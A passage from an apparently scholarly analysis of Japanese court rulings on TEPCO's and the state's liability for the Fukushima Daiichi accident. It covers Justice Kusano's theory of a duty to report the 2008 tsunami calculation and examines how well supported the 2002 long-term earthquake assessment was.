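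Justice Hiroyuki Kanno joined the majority but wrote that both TEPCO and the state seemed to have been "excessively slow" in checking the assessment and considering defences based on it. He thought the state should carry the main responsibility for compensating the victims, whether or not it was at fault, because nuclear power was national policy. But he also thought that, however terrible the accident, a court hearing a negligence claim had to apply the technical standards of the time.

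Justice Koichi Kusano, also in the majority, considered whether an earthquake only as large as the committee predicted would still have caused a meltdown if the state had done nothing, a possibility the others had left aside. If so, he thought it might be fair to hold the state liable for the damage that smaller earthquake would have done. He therefore examined the plant reactor by reactor.

The 1896 earthquake had shaken the land only moderately, so a repeat would probably have left the outside power lines standing. The shallower water would probably have left enough electrical equipment working to supply reactors 1 and 2. Reactor 3 was drawing power through reactor 2 that day because its own connection was under repair. Reactor 4 was empty, and its fuel was in a pool that stayed deep enough for more than eight days without being refilled. Kusano concluded that the predicted tsunami would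 probably not have caused a comparable accident. He was appalled at how much of this depended on luck, which he considered a strong argument that the state had breached its duty.

### Miura's dissent

Justice Mamoru Miura dissented and would have held the state liable. His opinion is the fullest defence of the long-term assessment in any of these rulings, and it starts from the purpose of the law. In 1992 the Supreme Court said that reactor regulation exists so that a serious disaster will not happen even by a remote chance. The technical standards applied whenever a tsunami was liable to damage a reactor. Miura read them as covering extremely rare tsunamis and as requiring officials to err on the side of safety when they were uncertain. In his view, officials could not wait for an established theory confidently predicting the tsunami, since earthquake science seldom offers one.

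The assessment met this standard. An expert body with a statutory role had produced it from the latest research, and its members had discussed the competing views before reaching a conclusion. Miura also thought the sediment theory was a weak reason to exclude Fukushima. A tsunami earthquake had struck off Nicaragua in 1992, at a trench without such a wedge, and the 1677 earthquake off Boso appeared to be another example. The theory might explain why some places are especially prone to these earthquakes without showing that other places are safe.

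Miura was more critical of the civil engineers' method. The engineers' main task had been to standardise how to calculate a tsunami's height, and Miura saw no sign that they had studied how to divide the sea into source regions as thoroughly. By drawing small regions around past earthquakes, they risked missing places where an earthquake could occur but none had been recorded. Miura also noted that employees of TEPCO and other power companies had sat on the subcommittee.

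On this view, the minister could have recognised the danger by July 2003, a year after the assessment came out. The benefits of electricity would not excuse a failure to act, because the constitution gives greater weight to people's lives and health.

Miura also disagreed with the majority about the defences. The 2008 calculation put the sea at around 10 metres inside the harbour, almost level with the ground around the reactors. Because such estimates are inexact, a prudent designer would have protected the eastern side as well. A sea wall would have taken years to build, and the emergency power equipment was on the ground floors and in the basements, where any flood could reach it. Miura would have required TEPCO to make those rooms and buildings watertight while it built the wall, and to keep that protection afterwards. Some plants in Japan and abroad had already taken such measures. In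 the 2008 calculation, the water was nearly five metres deep around one building that housed emergency equipment, so doors designed for that depth, with a margin, could have withstood the actual tsunami.

The majority had answered that hardly anyone proposed such measures for a flooded site before 2011. Miura replied that outside experts could not have debated them, because TEPCO had not published the calculation that made them necessary. This is a good reply, since a company should not benefit from a lack of debate that it helped to cause. But it does not prove that the doors would have held, and the criminal High Court later found no adequate evidence that they would. The dissent also concerned a regulator's duties, and Miura did not say that TEPCO's executives had committed a crime.

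### The shareholders' suit

The month after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Tokyo District Court decided a suit that shareholders had brought on TEPCO's behalf against five former directors. Any damages would go to the company. The judges treated the assessment as scientifically reliable knowledge that called for countermeasures, and held that all five had breached their duty of care by failing to order tsunami defences promptly.

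The court ordered Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and Masataka Shimizu, TEPCO's president at the time of the accident, to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen. The appeal judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, divides this into 7.0834 trillion yen for compensating victims, 4.6226 trillion for decontamination and waste storage, and 1.615 trillion for decommissioning the plant and treating contaminated water. The fifth director did not have to pay because his breach began only in about July 2010, when it may have been too late to prevent the accident.

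On 6 June 2025 a civil division of the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision and rejected the whole claim. The ruling could be appealed to the Supreme Court.

The civil judges started from a position that favoured the shareholders. Foreseeability required only that the directors could have foreseen a tsunami rising even slightly above the 10-metre ground, not one as large as the tsunami in 2011.

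The judges then asked how definite the danger had to be. They reasoned that directors had to order defences promptly only if the evidence showed that the tsunami could arrive at any time. In that case, nobody could responsibly run the reactors during years of construction, so the only adequate order would have been to shut the plant down while building the defences. They concluded that the evidence had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown.

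The judges thought a shutdown would have been very hard to justify in 2008. The same calculation showed water on the main site of TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Fukushima Daini, so that plant would have had to close too. The two plants together produced about 23% of the electricity that TEPCO's area used in a year. TEPCO's nuclear fuel cost 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.9 to 11.2 yen for the fuel in its thermal plants, so electricity bills would eventually have risen. The directors would have needed to justify the shutdown to people worried about the economy as well as people worried about a meltdown.

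The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have taken a cheaper measure, making the buildings watertight in about two years without waiting for a sea wall. The judges rejected this because engineers at the time would not have relied on doors alone against water three to five metres above the site, and because no research showed that the tsunami would come only after the doors were ready.

The judges' second reason is only partly convincing. By the committee's figures, the chance of a tsunami earthquake on any one stretch of the trench during two years of construction was about 0.4%. Miura cited an international safety target for existing reactors of no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant, but the judges were right to the extent that anyone who fully believed the committee's figures would have found it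 hard to defend running the reactors even for those two years.

The directors, however, had reason to be only partly confident in the figures. Someone who thinks an alarming forecast is as likely to be right as wrong may be unable to justify closing two power stations but still have a duty to order watertight doors. By treating a shutdown as the only adequate response, the judges ruled out any duty to take a smaller precaution on weaker evidence.

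They said that power companies should respect the assessment and that a 6% chance in 30 years was not low, but they shared the criminal courts' doubts about the grounds for the assessment.

The civil judges also looked at how the committee had reached its conclusions. When members doubted whether the 1611 earthquake had occurred off Sanriku, an official from the secretariat said it would be better to place it there as a warning. The member leading the discussion worried that counting fewer earthquakes would lower the probability and weaken the warning. The judges concluded that the committee had settled some disputed points partly for the sake of public safety.

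This weakens the attorneys' argument that the finding was purely scientific, but it mainly affects the probability estimate. Counting two earthquakes in 400 years instead of three lowers the chance of another somewhere in the zone within 30 years from about 20% to 14%. The lower count matters less to the claim that one could happen off Fukushima, because the committee based that claim on the structure of the plate boundary.

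The judges also disagreed with the attorneys about the cautious opening passage. They found that the Cabinet Office was concerned about the strength of the evidence as well as the money. It had seen a draft and worried that no geological survey supported the forecast for places with no recorded tsunami earthquake. It would have preferred the committee not to publish at all.

The shareholders had argued for a stronger presumption than the one in the criminal case. They said a nuclear operator should adopt even a minority view if it has some scientific basis, unless the operator can show that the view is wrong or the danger negligible. The judges replied that Muto had not ignored the assessment, because he had sent it to the civil engineers for study and intended to build whatever defences they found necessary. No one inside or outside the company who heard about this plan had told him the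 danger was too urgent to wait.

The shareholders also lost on the apprehension theory's main idea, that a vague awareness of danger is enough for foreseeability, although the judges did not name the theory. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate victims even when nobody was at fault, but the judges refused to extend that approach to individual directors by accepting such a vague awareness. Yet they added that, after Fukushima, the law should move towards requiring less specific foresight before holding directors of nuclear companies liable. A director who received a similar warning today might therefore find it harder to justify waiting.

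### Why the judges disagreed

| Ruling | Foreseeable from the assessment? | Main measure considered | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai High Court, 2020 | Yes, by the end of 2002 | A government order to protect the plant | Civil |
| Supreme Court majority, June 2022 | Not decided | A sea wall | Civil |
| Miura's dissent, June 2022 | Yes, by July 2003 | A sea wall and watertight rooms | Civil |
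| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Yes | Prompt tsunami defences | Civil |
| Tokyo High Court, January 2023 | Not proved | A shutdown | Criminal |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | No | A shutdown | Civil |

In June 2025 the executives won in the Tokyo High Court, where the civil judges did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges reached the same conclusion as the criminal courts about the same assessment and mostly the same men. Their ruling weakens Maeda's view that the prosecution's burden was decisive in the criminal case, although the earlier split between the civil and criminal courts had supported it. The two standards are also closer in Japan than in countries where a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, because a Japanese claimant must generally establish the facts to a high degree of probability. The criminal standard may still matter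 to a judge who finds the case very close.

The measure demanded fits the pattern much better. Judges who had walls, doors or a government order in mind found the tsunami foreseeable or left the question open, while those who had a shutdown in mind found that it was not foreseeable. One would expect this if foreseeability depends on the measure the defendant allegedly should have taken.

But the judges partly chose the measure themselves. The prosecution had based the criminal case on a shutdown. The shareholders had asked for something cheaper, and the judges replaced that with a shutdown. If they had accepted that watertight doors were worth ordering on their own, the assessment might have been enough for them too.

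Opinions of the assessment also differed, most visibly between Miura and the civil judges of 2025. Miura thought the low confidence rating merely confirmed that data were scarce, which everyone knew, while the judges counted it against foreseeability. The national disaster planners had left Fukushima out, which Miura attributed to policy. The judges held that, whatever the planners' reasons, their decision could not count as support for the science.

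Even so, both sides accepted that a respected committee had made a plausible forecast from very few earthquakes, and neither claimed that anyone had proved it right or wrong. They differed mainly over who should bear the risk of that uncertainty. Miura treated it as a reason to build more protection, because the safety rules he was interpreting required the state to guard against extremely rare events. The civil judges were deciding whether individuals were at fault, so they treated it as a reason not to blame them.

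## Justice Kusano's view that a disputed warning must be reported

Koichi Kusano was one of the three justices who made the acquittals final in March 2025. He thought the executives could have taken an easier option than the one the courts had debated, by giving the 2008 calculation to the government and letting officials decide what to do about it. They would not have needed to decide whether the long-term assessment was right.

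Kusano made this argument in a supplementary opinion at the end of the Supreme Court's 2025 decision. In a supplementary opinion, a justice agrees with the result and adds further reasons. Kusano conceded that readers might find his opinion superfluous, since nobody had charged the executives with failing to report anything. But he believed that after a disaster on this scale, part of a justice's job was to make clear what the executives should have done, so that Japan would not repeat the tragedy.

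### From a shutdown to a report

Kusano began by agreeing with the majority. As board members, the executives could lawfully have made TEPCO start building tsunami defences. But the case the appointed attorneys had brought turned only on a shutdown, which would have seriously affected national energy policy and people's lives. The executives could have ordered one on their own judgment only if a tsunami was probable enough for them to justify the decision to TEPCO's stakeholders. Kusano saw nothing unreasonable in the lower courts' finding that they lacked grounds for such a decision.

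He then turned to the Electricity Business Act. Article 39 required TEPCO to keep its plant up to the economy ministry's technical standards, and Article 40 gave the minister the power to enforce them, which was at issue in the suits against the state that the Supreme Court ruled on in 2022. The law therefore provided a way for protective work to begin even if the executives did not order it. Kusano inferred that their most urgent responsibility was to report important safety information promptly so that this system could work.

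Similarly, a drug company that hears of a few unexplained deaths among patients may not have enough evidence to withdraw the medicine, but it can report the deaths to the health ministry that week.

Kusano's argument fits the High Court's principle that foreseeability depends on the measure demanded. A report imposes almost no burden, and much weaker evidence should therefore be enough to require one. The District Court had raised the difficulty of winning consent for a shutdown without a government order. A report could have eased that difficulty by prompting such an order.

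### Three grounds for the duty

Kusano did not cite a statute that specifically required TEPCO to report this calculation. He inferred the duty mainly from three facts:

- The assessment reflected the research of the official expert body on earthquake disaster prevention, so it had a weight that nobody could overlook, even though not all specialists fully agreed with it.
- In the seismic safety review, NISA had already told TEPCO to re-examine the plant and report the results.
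- The calculated wave of 15.707 metres could have had a very large effect on the site.

Kusano examined that effect in his 2022 opinion and found that the wave would probably have disabled the emergency power of every reactor except reactor 6. It would have submerged the cooling pumps on the 4-metre ground and flooded electrical panels in a basement near where the water came in. At the switchyard for reactors 3 and 4, the water would have been more than 3.5 metres deep. He thought luck would probably have saved the plant, but nobody in 2008 could have relied on that.

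TEPCO had the calculation by April 2008 and reported it to the state on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Kusano counted this as a delay of more than two years and ten months.

TEPCO could object that NISA had asked for the results of a re-examination, and that a trial calculation based on a disputed source was not yet a result. Muto had asked for a study by the civil engineers because he doubted the source. But if a company may wait to report until specialists agree, it can keep the regulator uninformed for as long as the dispute lasts. The High Court's reasoning also leaves room for a duty to report. The court excused Muto for not thinking that the calculation required immediate protective work, but it treated any study the seismic safety review required as a separate matter.

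Kusano's description of the calculation is more open to challenge. He said it correctly applied the civil engineers' method to the assessment, whereas the High Court thought the two documents were too different to combine in this way. This disagreement matters less to whether the calculation had to be reported than to whether the plant had to be shut down, because NISA could have asked its own advisers whether the combination made sense.

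### How a report could have stopped the reactors

To convict someone of negligence for failing to report, a court would also have to find that the report would have prevented the deaths and injuries. Kusano thought this could have happened in five steps:

1. TEPCO reports the calculation soon after April 2008.
2. The economy minister promptly orders TEPCO to protect the plant against the calculated tsunami.
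3. Each reactor stops for its regular inspection, which the law required at intervals of no more than 13 months.
4. The inspection has to confirm that the reactor meets the technical standards, so it cannot end until the defences are finished.
5. TEPCO cannot finish them by 11 March 2011, so reactors 1 to 4 are all idle when the tsunami arrives.

The minister could have delayed the order until about 11 February 2010, some 22 months after TEPCO received the calculation, and every reactor would still have stopped by 11 March 2011. In practice the minister would have needed to issue it somewhat earlier, because a reactor still gives off a great deal of heat just after it stops.

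The events at reactor 4 support the last step. It had already been shut down for an inspection, and the fuel in its storage pool stayed covered with water even though the tsunami cut off all power to the reactor. If the other three reactors had also been idle for months, their fuel would have been cooler and the staff would have had more time to restore power or bring in water. In the actual accident, reactors 1 and 2 took up so many people and so much equipment that the staff began trying to restore power to reactor 3 very late.

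Kusano had joined the 2022 majority, which held that a government order would probably have produced a sea wall too small for the actual tsunami. His 2025 opinion is compatible with that ruling because it does not depend on the wall stopping the tsunami. In his account, the reactors would have been safe because TEPCO would still have been building the wall. Justice Kanno made a related point in 2022, writing that TEPCO and the regulator would have considered a temporary shutdown until the wall was ready.

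This makes the outcome depend oddly on timing. If the minister had issued the order in 2003, TEPCO might have finished the wall, passed its inspections and restarted the reactors before the 2011 tsunami, which would then have flooded a running plant. An order in 2009 would have left the reactors idle when the tsunami struck. A defendant could therefore argue that the report would have prevented the accident only by coincidence. A reasonable reply is that the inspection rules exist to keep an unprotected reactor from running, and an idle reactor is safer in any tsunami, including one larger than anybody predicted.

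### Whether the regulator would have acted

Kusano recognised that the order was the uncertain step. He wrote that the question of whether the state would have issued it without delay needed careful study, including how that question related to whether the state should have.

A report from TEPCO would not have been NISA's first warning of a possible tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. NISA already knew of the assessment, but treated it as reference material and ordered no defences in response. But TEPCO had not told NISA about the 15.7-metre figure, from a calculation that showed water around the main buildings of one plant. The assessment described an earthquake somewhere along 800 km of trench, so nobody could tell from it alone whether a particular plant was safe. TEPCO eventually reported the figure four days before the tsunami, too late to show how NISA would have responded.

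An order was also less certain because of the legal test for issuing one. From 2005, the technical standard required protection where an "anticipated" tsunami might make a reactor unsafe. To find that the plant fell short, officials would have had to decide whether they should anticipate a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, which the seismologists disputed. A report from TEPCO would have passed that question to the regulator without settling it.

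Officials could also choose how to respond. In one suit against the state, summarised by Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2026), the judges found that a tsunami above the plant's ground level was foreseeable, though not to a high degree. They held that the state had wide discretion over which powers to use, because deciding what to require of the operator took advanced scientific and technical judgment. NISA might have asked TEPCO to address the figure in the seismic safety review, without formally finding that the plant broke the standards. The reactors had kept running during that review, so this response might not have stopped them.

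Some of the executives' strongest critics also gave reason to doubt that NISA would have acted. In August 2015 Hiroyuki Kawai and two other lawyers for the residents who had filed the criminal complaint asked a citizens' panel to have eight people indicted. The eight included three NISA officials who had reviewed tsunami defences or been responsible for the reviews. The lawyers called the relationship between NISA and TEPCO a twisted form of "complicity". This was one side's accusation, and only the three executives stood trial. But if it was true, a prompt report might have gone to officials who were willing to let TEPCO wait.

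An executive would not necessarily escape blame by showing that the regulator was lax. Suppose a nurse fails to pass on an alarming blood test and the patient dies. The nurse can hardly argue that the doctor was careless and would have ignored the result, because a court may reasonably assume that the doctor would have given the required treatment. But if competent doctors disagree about whether such a result calls for treatment, the prosecution has to show that this doctor would have given it.

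Kusano's theory also depends on whether the law required the minister to order defences. If it did, as Justice Miura believed, a court could reasonably assume that the minister would have ordered them. If the minister was free to wait for the civil engineers, the prosecution would have to prove what officials would actually have done, and NISA's record makes that hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

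### What the executives would have had to foresee

Even on a charge of failing to report, the prosecution would have had to prove that the executives could have foreseen the harm. Kusano did not say how strong their grounds for foreseeing it needed to be. If less burdensome measures require weaker grounds, the 2008 calculation may have been enough. But if every charge of negligence requires a realistic possibility, a charge of failing to report would have failed for the same reason as the actual charge. The majority applied that standard to the charge about protective measures and did not consider a failure to report.

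In his 2025 commentary, Maeda read the majority as confirming that a feeling of unease is not always enough for criminal negligence. The duty to report that Kusano described comes close to the apprehension theory, because it links a disputed danger to a precaution that imposes little burden. But it is narrower in practice, because it rests on an official assessment, an existing instruction from the regulator and a calculation for a particular site, rather than on a vague worry.

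The 2017 decision on the JR West derailment shows why a site-specific calculation matters. The accident killed 106 people on a curve that had no automatic system to stop a speeding train. The Supreme Court held that common knowledge that a train going much too fast would leave the track was not enough to make the company's management negligent. Maeda explains that there was no evidence that people inside the company thought this curve was more dangerous than others. TEPCO, by contrast, had a calculation showing a specific danger at Fukushima Daiichi.

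A prosecutor would also have had to show what each man knew and was responsible for reporting. Kusano described the duty as TEPCO's, then discussed what would have happened if the executives had fulfilled it, without explaining how the company's duty became each executive's. Takekuro heard from Muto only in early August 2008 that a calculation based on the assessment had given a high water level. That still left about 18 months before the last date on which an order could have stopped every reactor in time. The case against Katsumata would have been harder because the District Court found that he did not know what the assessment contained.

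### Why the theory could not lead to a conviction

A Japanese criminal court can convict only on the facts the prosecution has charged. According to the High Court's account of the indictment, prosecutors did not accuse the executives of withholding the calculation from the state, so the courts never tried the questions Kusano's theory depends on, such as what NISA would have done with a report.

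Kusano thought the two accusations concerned the same underlying events, so the appointed attorneys could have applied to amend the charge. But he did not think the lower courts had broken the law by failing to order or encourage them to do so. The acquittals are now final, and because the events are the same, the rule against trying someone twice prevents a new prosecution of Takekuro or Muto for failing to report.

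Kusano wrote only that there might have been room to argue that failing to report was a crime, not that the men were guilty. The other two justices did not join his opinion, and a supplementary opinion does not bind later courts. Prosecutors in a future case could still use his opinion to frame a charge, and judges could adopt its reasoning if they found it persuasive.

Two accounts of the ruling gave the opinion less attention than one might have expected. Maeda discussed it in the last of eight points and did not assess the causal argument. He noted that Kusano had agreed with the acquittals, and thought it impossible to predict how the opinion would affect civil claims. CNIC criticised the acquittals but did not mention the opinion in its report on them.

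On 2 September 2026, eighteen months after Kusano's opinion, the Osaka District Court rejected a claim against the state. The 221 plaintiffs, who had fled to the Osaka area and elsewhere, were seeking 2.9 billion yen from the state and TEPCO (Xinhua, 2026). The court ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about 90 million yen. It held that the state was not liable because the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the state had regulated TEPCO. The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

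## How well supported the assessment was and how far experts disagreed

The duty to report that Kusano described would have applied whether or not the long-term assessment was scientifically defensible. But the acquittals depended on how well supported it was, because the criminal courts held that only well-grounded information could have obliged the executives to stop the reactors. In *Questions Raised by the Case of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant*, the criminal law scholar Tanii (2024) asks whether the assessment was really so unreliable. Tanii relies mainly on the shareholder ruling of July 2022, which the Tokyo High Court has since reversed, so the question has to be answered from the seismology.

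### Three earthquakes and one plate boundary

The Earthquake Research Committee had little evidence. Records from before the seventeenth century are incomplete, so it considered only the period since about 1600, in which it identified three tsunami earthquakes, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Researchers had located the sources of the 1611 and 1896 earthquakes near the axis of the trench, partly by simulating the tsunamis. The committee used these sources to define a typical fault, about 200 km long and 50 km wide, along the trench.

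The three earthquakes had not clearly repeated in one place. Forecasters had a general method for such cases, which the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki (2005) described in a summary of Japan's national earthquake hazard map. They make a separate forecast for each known source where an earthquake recurs. If they do not know where the next one will start, they mark out an area, assume it will start somewhere inside, and estimate the frequency from the area's history. The map had to allow for every earthquake that might occur, including those in places without records.

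The forecast for Fukushima therefore depended on where the committee drew the edges of the area. It drew a single area because the plate boundary looked similar throughout. According to the 2025 civil appeal judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the similarity was that the boundary is nearly flat at the trench and gradually steepens, and that the plate there has only recently begun to sink. The committee did not mean that the seabed and the underlying rocks were the same in detail.

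The assessment could have cited more evidence. In 1980, Fukao and Kanjo reported that low-frequency earthquakes, which release their energy unusually slowly, cluster between the trench and a line about 50 km landward. Tsunami earthquakes are also slow, so this pattern gave some reason to treat the strip as one zone. Two seismologists who had worked on the assessment testified that the committee had this paper in mind. The Tokyo High Court replied that the assessment did not cite the paper and that the committee had made the zone 70 km wide for other reasons.

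This is a fair criticism of the document, because a plant operator could not weigh reasons that the committee had left out. It is a weaker criticism of the science, since the paper had been in print for 22 years. But when a TEPCO engineer asked a member of the drafting group for the grounds in August 2002, the member did not mention the paper. According to the civil judgment, he answered that the sources of the 1611 and 1677 earthquakes were unclear, so nobody could tell where along the trench such an earthquake would start. On this account, "anywhere" partly meant that the group did not know where the earlier earthquakes had occurred.

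### Differences between north and south

The main scientific objection concerned sediment. As the Pacific plate sinks, soft sediment can pile up in a wedge against the edge of the upper plate. A fault that slips slowly through this sediment may lift the seabed a long way without shaking the land much, which would explain tsunami earthquakes. Several papers published before and after 2002 reported that seabed structure, including this wedge, differed between the northern and southern parts of the trench.

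In 2003, two researchers wrote that tsunami earthquakes were probably giant low-frequency earthquakes, which might also occur off Fukushima and Ibaraki. But they noted that loose sediment was conspicuous only off Sanriku, so an earthquake farther south might not cause a large tsunami.

The judges disagreed about how well established the sediment theory was. The criminal trial judges found that seismologists widely accepted a link between the wedge and tsunami earthquakes, and criticised the committee for not responding to it. The civil judges in 2025 called the link influential but still a hypothesis. They also considered it a hypothesis that similar topography along the trench would produce similar earthquakes. If the civil judges were right, the committee had preferred one unproven idea to another without explaining why, which is less serious than ignoring settled science.

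Other papers reported that the plates stick together to different degrees in the north and south. Seismologists also generally believed in 2002 that strain builds up on a plate boundary and is released roughly every 100 to 150 years, so a stretch that had been quiet for 400 years seemed to be storing little strain.

The drafting group argued most about the 1611 earthquake. One member suspected that it had started much farther north, near the Kuril Trench. Another answered that people in Miyako, on the Sanriku coast, had heard a sound, and that the recorded damage ran from around Miyako south to the mouth of the Abukuma River. The second member had published papers attributing the tsunami to an undersea landslide, but did not argue for that theory in the meetings.

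In a 2003 paper, the first member withdrew the idea that the 1611 earthquake had started off Hokkaido. The second later came to think that a tsunami earthquake was more likely than the main alternative, a break within the sinking plate. The case for counting the 1611 earthquake therefore grew somewhat stronger after 2002. The High Court, however, reasoned that the earthquake was hard to classify at all, because even a member of the group kept changing his mind.

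The source of the 1677 earthquake was uncertain too. The High Court noted that a 1997 report by four government bodies had placed it in a different region from the Sanriku earthquakes. That region ran from Fukushima to Boso, so the report's division gave a reason not to assume that an earthquake like the 1896 Sanriku one could occur off Fukushima, but also a reason to think that one like the 1677 earthquake could.

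Some experts doubted the forecast more strongly. When TEPCO consulted academics in October 2008, an associate professor said he did not think the earthquake the committee described would occur off Fukushima or Ibaraki. A professor who had helped draft the assessment said it did not mean that the sea from Fukushima to Boso was the same as the sea off Sanriku.

### How much three earthquakes can show

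Before 2011, no one knew of any tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. This is weak evidence that the area does not produce them, because the whole trench had only three in 400 years. If the committee was right and each earthquake was equally likely to break any of the four 200 km stretches, the chance that all three missed the stretch off Fukushima was (3/4)³, or about 42%.

Three earthquakes are also too few to show that the danger is evenly spread. The committee placed two of them off Sanriku and one off Boso, a pattern that could arise either if the risk were uniform or if Sanriku were especially prone to such earthquakes.

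The committee's 30-year probabilities, about 20% for the whole zone and 6% for a given 200 km stretch, are also uncertain because they come from an average over only three events. A standard 95% confidence interval for the whole zone runs from about 5% to 48%. For a single stretch, it runs from about 1% to 15%, even assuming the danger is the same everywhere.

The drafting group knew that the evidence for its assessment was limited. The professor who led the group told the division above it that two assumptions would probably leave problems: that three earthquakes had occurred in 400 years, and that they occurred uniformly along the trench. At a meeting of the Earthquake Research Committee on 10 July 2002, three weeks before publication, the chairman suggested that future work might divide the zone and treat the sea off Fukushima separately.

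### The Cabinet Office's objection and the confidence ratings

Cabinet Office officials objected to the draft in writing, according to the civil judgment. They complained that the committee's calculation gave the same chance of an earthquake every year, whereas people expect the chance to rise as time passes since the last one. The officials attributed this to the very small amount of data. They also objected that the committee had extended the forecast to places with no recorded earthquake because those places resembled others that had one. The officials wrote that nothing guaranteed earthquakes would happen there too, so governments should think carefully before investing heavily in defences.

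After several exchanges, the Earthquake Headquarters added the caveat on the first page. It mentions errors in the probabilities and predicted magnitudes, but not the boundaries of the zone, which were the subject of the second complaint. A reader could learn from it that the 20% probability was uncertain, but not that officials doubted whether the forecast should cover Fukushima.

The confidence ratings began when members of the Earthquake Headquarters' policy committee suggested on 26 August 2002 that people also needed to know how precise each forecast was. The drafting group then ranked its forecasts by the amount and quality of the data behind them. In March 2003, the Earthquake Headquarters published grades from A to D for the location, size and probability of each predicted earthquake. It stressed that the probability grade showed how certain the figure was, not how soon the earthquake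 might come.

The committee gave the tsunami earthquake a C ("somewhat low") for location, an A for size and a C for probability. It gave a C for location when it expected an earthquake somewhere in the zone, but only one to three similar ones had occurred there and nobody could say where the next would strike. It gave a C for probability when it had calculated the rate from only two to four earthquakes.

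| Grade | Location: the other 17 forecasts | Probability: the other 17 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| A (high) | 4 | 4 |
| B (medium) | 9 | 7 |
| C (somewhat low) | 4 | 4 |
| D (low) | 0 | 2 |

Of the other 17 forecasts, 13 had a better grade for location and 11 had a better grade for probability. The forecasts for the Nankai and Tonankai earthquakes, off south-western Japan, received an A in all three categories.

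The High Court reasoned that the C grades for location and probability together made the overall confidence fairly low. This partly counts the same weakness twice, because both grades reflect the shortage of known earthquakes. A forecast could get an A for location only if large earthquakes had repeatedly broken almost the same area, so no forecast for a place without recorded earthquakes could get one, however sound its reasoning. A C for probability also means that the true chance could be higher than the published figure as well as lower.

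Still, the ratings gave TEPCO reason to be cautious about the assessment, and they came from its own publisher, the Earthquake Headquarters. When the Headquarters partly revised the assessment in March 2009, it added the ratings to the document itself. According to the High Court, the revision offered no new grounds for the forecast.

### What the experts said when asked

The best evidence of how far specialists disagreed comes from two surveys for the JSCE. Its tsunami subcommittee was developing a method for estimating how often waves of a given height would reach a nuclear plant. When experts disagree about an input to such an estimate, analysts list the competing views as branches of a "logic tree" and weight each by how likely it is to be right, with the weights adding up to 1.

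The JSCE sent its 2004 survey to 31 members and secretaries of the subcommittee and five outside experts, and 35 of the 36 replied. It told them to answer only questions in their own fields and to give more weight to the view they found more plausible. One question asked whether tsunami earthquakes could occur only off Sanriku and Boso or anywhere along the trench.

| Respondents in 2004 | Only off Sanriku and Boso | Anywhere along the trench |
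|---|---|---|
| Five seismologists | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| The five seismologists and four other specialists | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| All who answered | 0.59 | 0.41 |

These averages come from the High Court. The civil judgment lists the individual answers of six seismologists. Two gave "anywhere" a weight of 1, two gave it 0.5, and two gave it 0.3. Their average is 0.6, and leaving out one of the 0.5 answers gives the criminal court's 0.62. The two judgments therefore seem to differ only over who counted as a seismologist. Because the figure is an average of weights, 0.62 does not mean that 62% of seismologists agreed with the committee.

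The two respondents who gave full weight to "anywhere", an answer of 1, were the professor who had led the drafting and a member of the Earthquake Research Committee. Two others who had sat in the drafting group gave it only half, although nobody in the group had objected to the final text. The civil judges thought an answer of 1 was doubtful in a survey meant to measure uncertainty. Without those two answers, the average falls to 0.4. But even the most sceptical of the six gave the committee a 30% chance of being right.

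The High Court dates the second survey to 2009, while the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Results of the Survey on Logic-Tree Weights (Fiscal 2008)* (2014) assigns it to the fiscal year that ended in March 2009. The society sent out 39 forms and received 34 back, and each question got between 10 and 28 answers. On most questions, it counted each seismologist's answer four times to give more influence to those who knew the subject best.

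This time, eleven experts weighed three views. On average, they gave a weight of 0.35 to the view that tsunami earthquakes occur only off Sanriku and Boso, 0.32 to the view that such earthquakes can occur anywhere but with less slip in the south, and 0.33 to the view that one like the 1896 earthquake can occur anywhere. The two views under which Fukushima was at risk had a combined weight of 0.65, but the 15.7-metre calculation relied on the last view alone.

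The appointed attorneys argued that these results confirmed the assessment's reliability. The High Court disagreed for three reasons:

- The JSCE had not followed the procedure recommended by an American expert committee on seismic hazard, which put great weight on how analysts gather opinions and on finding the range of views in the whole scientific community.
- The answers were widely scattered.
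- The respondents did not all seem to have understood the questions in the same way.

The lack of a proper procedure is a good reason not to trust the average to two decimal places. There were so few seismologists that one person changing a weight from 1 to 0.5 would have moved the average by about a tenth. The possible misunderstanding of the weights could be more serious, because someone who gave a weight of 0.5 may have meant only that the earthquake could not be ruled out.

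The spread in the experts' answers is a weaker reason to discount the surveys. It shows that the experts disagreed, which refutes the claim that seismologists broadly accepted the assessment. But the court had to decide whether the tsunami was a realistic possibility, and a danger can be realistic even if most experts are not convinced of it. The surveys suggest that specialists took the committee's view seriously but were far from sure of it.

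### The chance of a wave above 10 metres

TEPCO used the survey results to estimate how often a tsunami would rise above the 10-metre ground. The affiliated firm that later made the 2008 calculation gave each of the two views in the first survey a weight of 0.5 in its 2004 hazard analysis. It estimated that a tsunami higher than 10 metres would reach reactors 1 to 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years.

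Giving the assessment only half weight lowered this figure by at most half. Let *A* be the yearly chance of such a wave if tsunami earthquakes occur only off Sanriku and Boso, and *B* the chance if they occur anywhere. The firm's estimate was 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. Since *A* cannot be negative, *B* is at most twice the estimate. In this model, even someone who fully believed the committee would have expected such a wave less than about twice in 100,000 years.

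This is surprising given the committee's rate of one earthquake every 530 years on a given stretch. If both figures are right, at most about one in a hundred such earthquakes off Fukushima could have sent a wave above 10 metres to these reactors. The danger looks much greater in the 2008 calculation because the firm used the highest result from many simulations, at the worst point of the site. According to the civil judgment, the water in front of reactors 1 to 4 reached only 9.3 metres in that calculation.

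The firm's second hazard analysis, delivered on 28 March 2011, 17 days after the disaster, gave a far higher figure. It used weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three views in the second survey. The firm now estimated that a tsunami would exceed 10 metres at reactor 4 slightly less than once in 10,000 years, and 15 metres slightly less than once in 100,000 years. By the same arithmetic as before, giving full weight to the view that an 1896-type earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench would at most quadruple the 10-metre figure.

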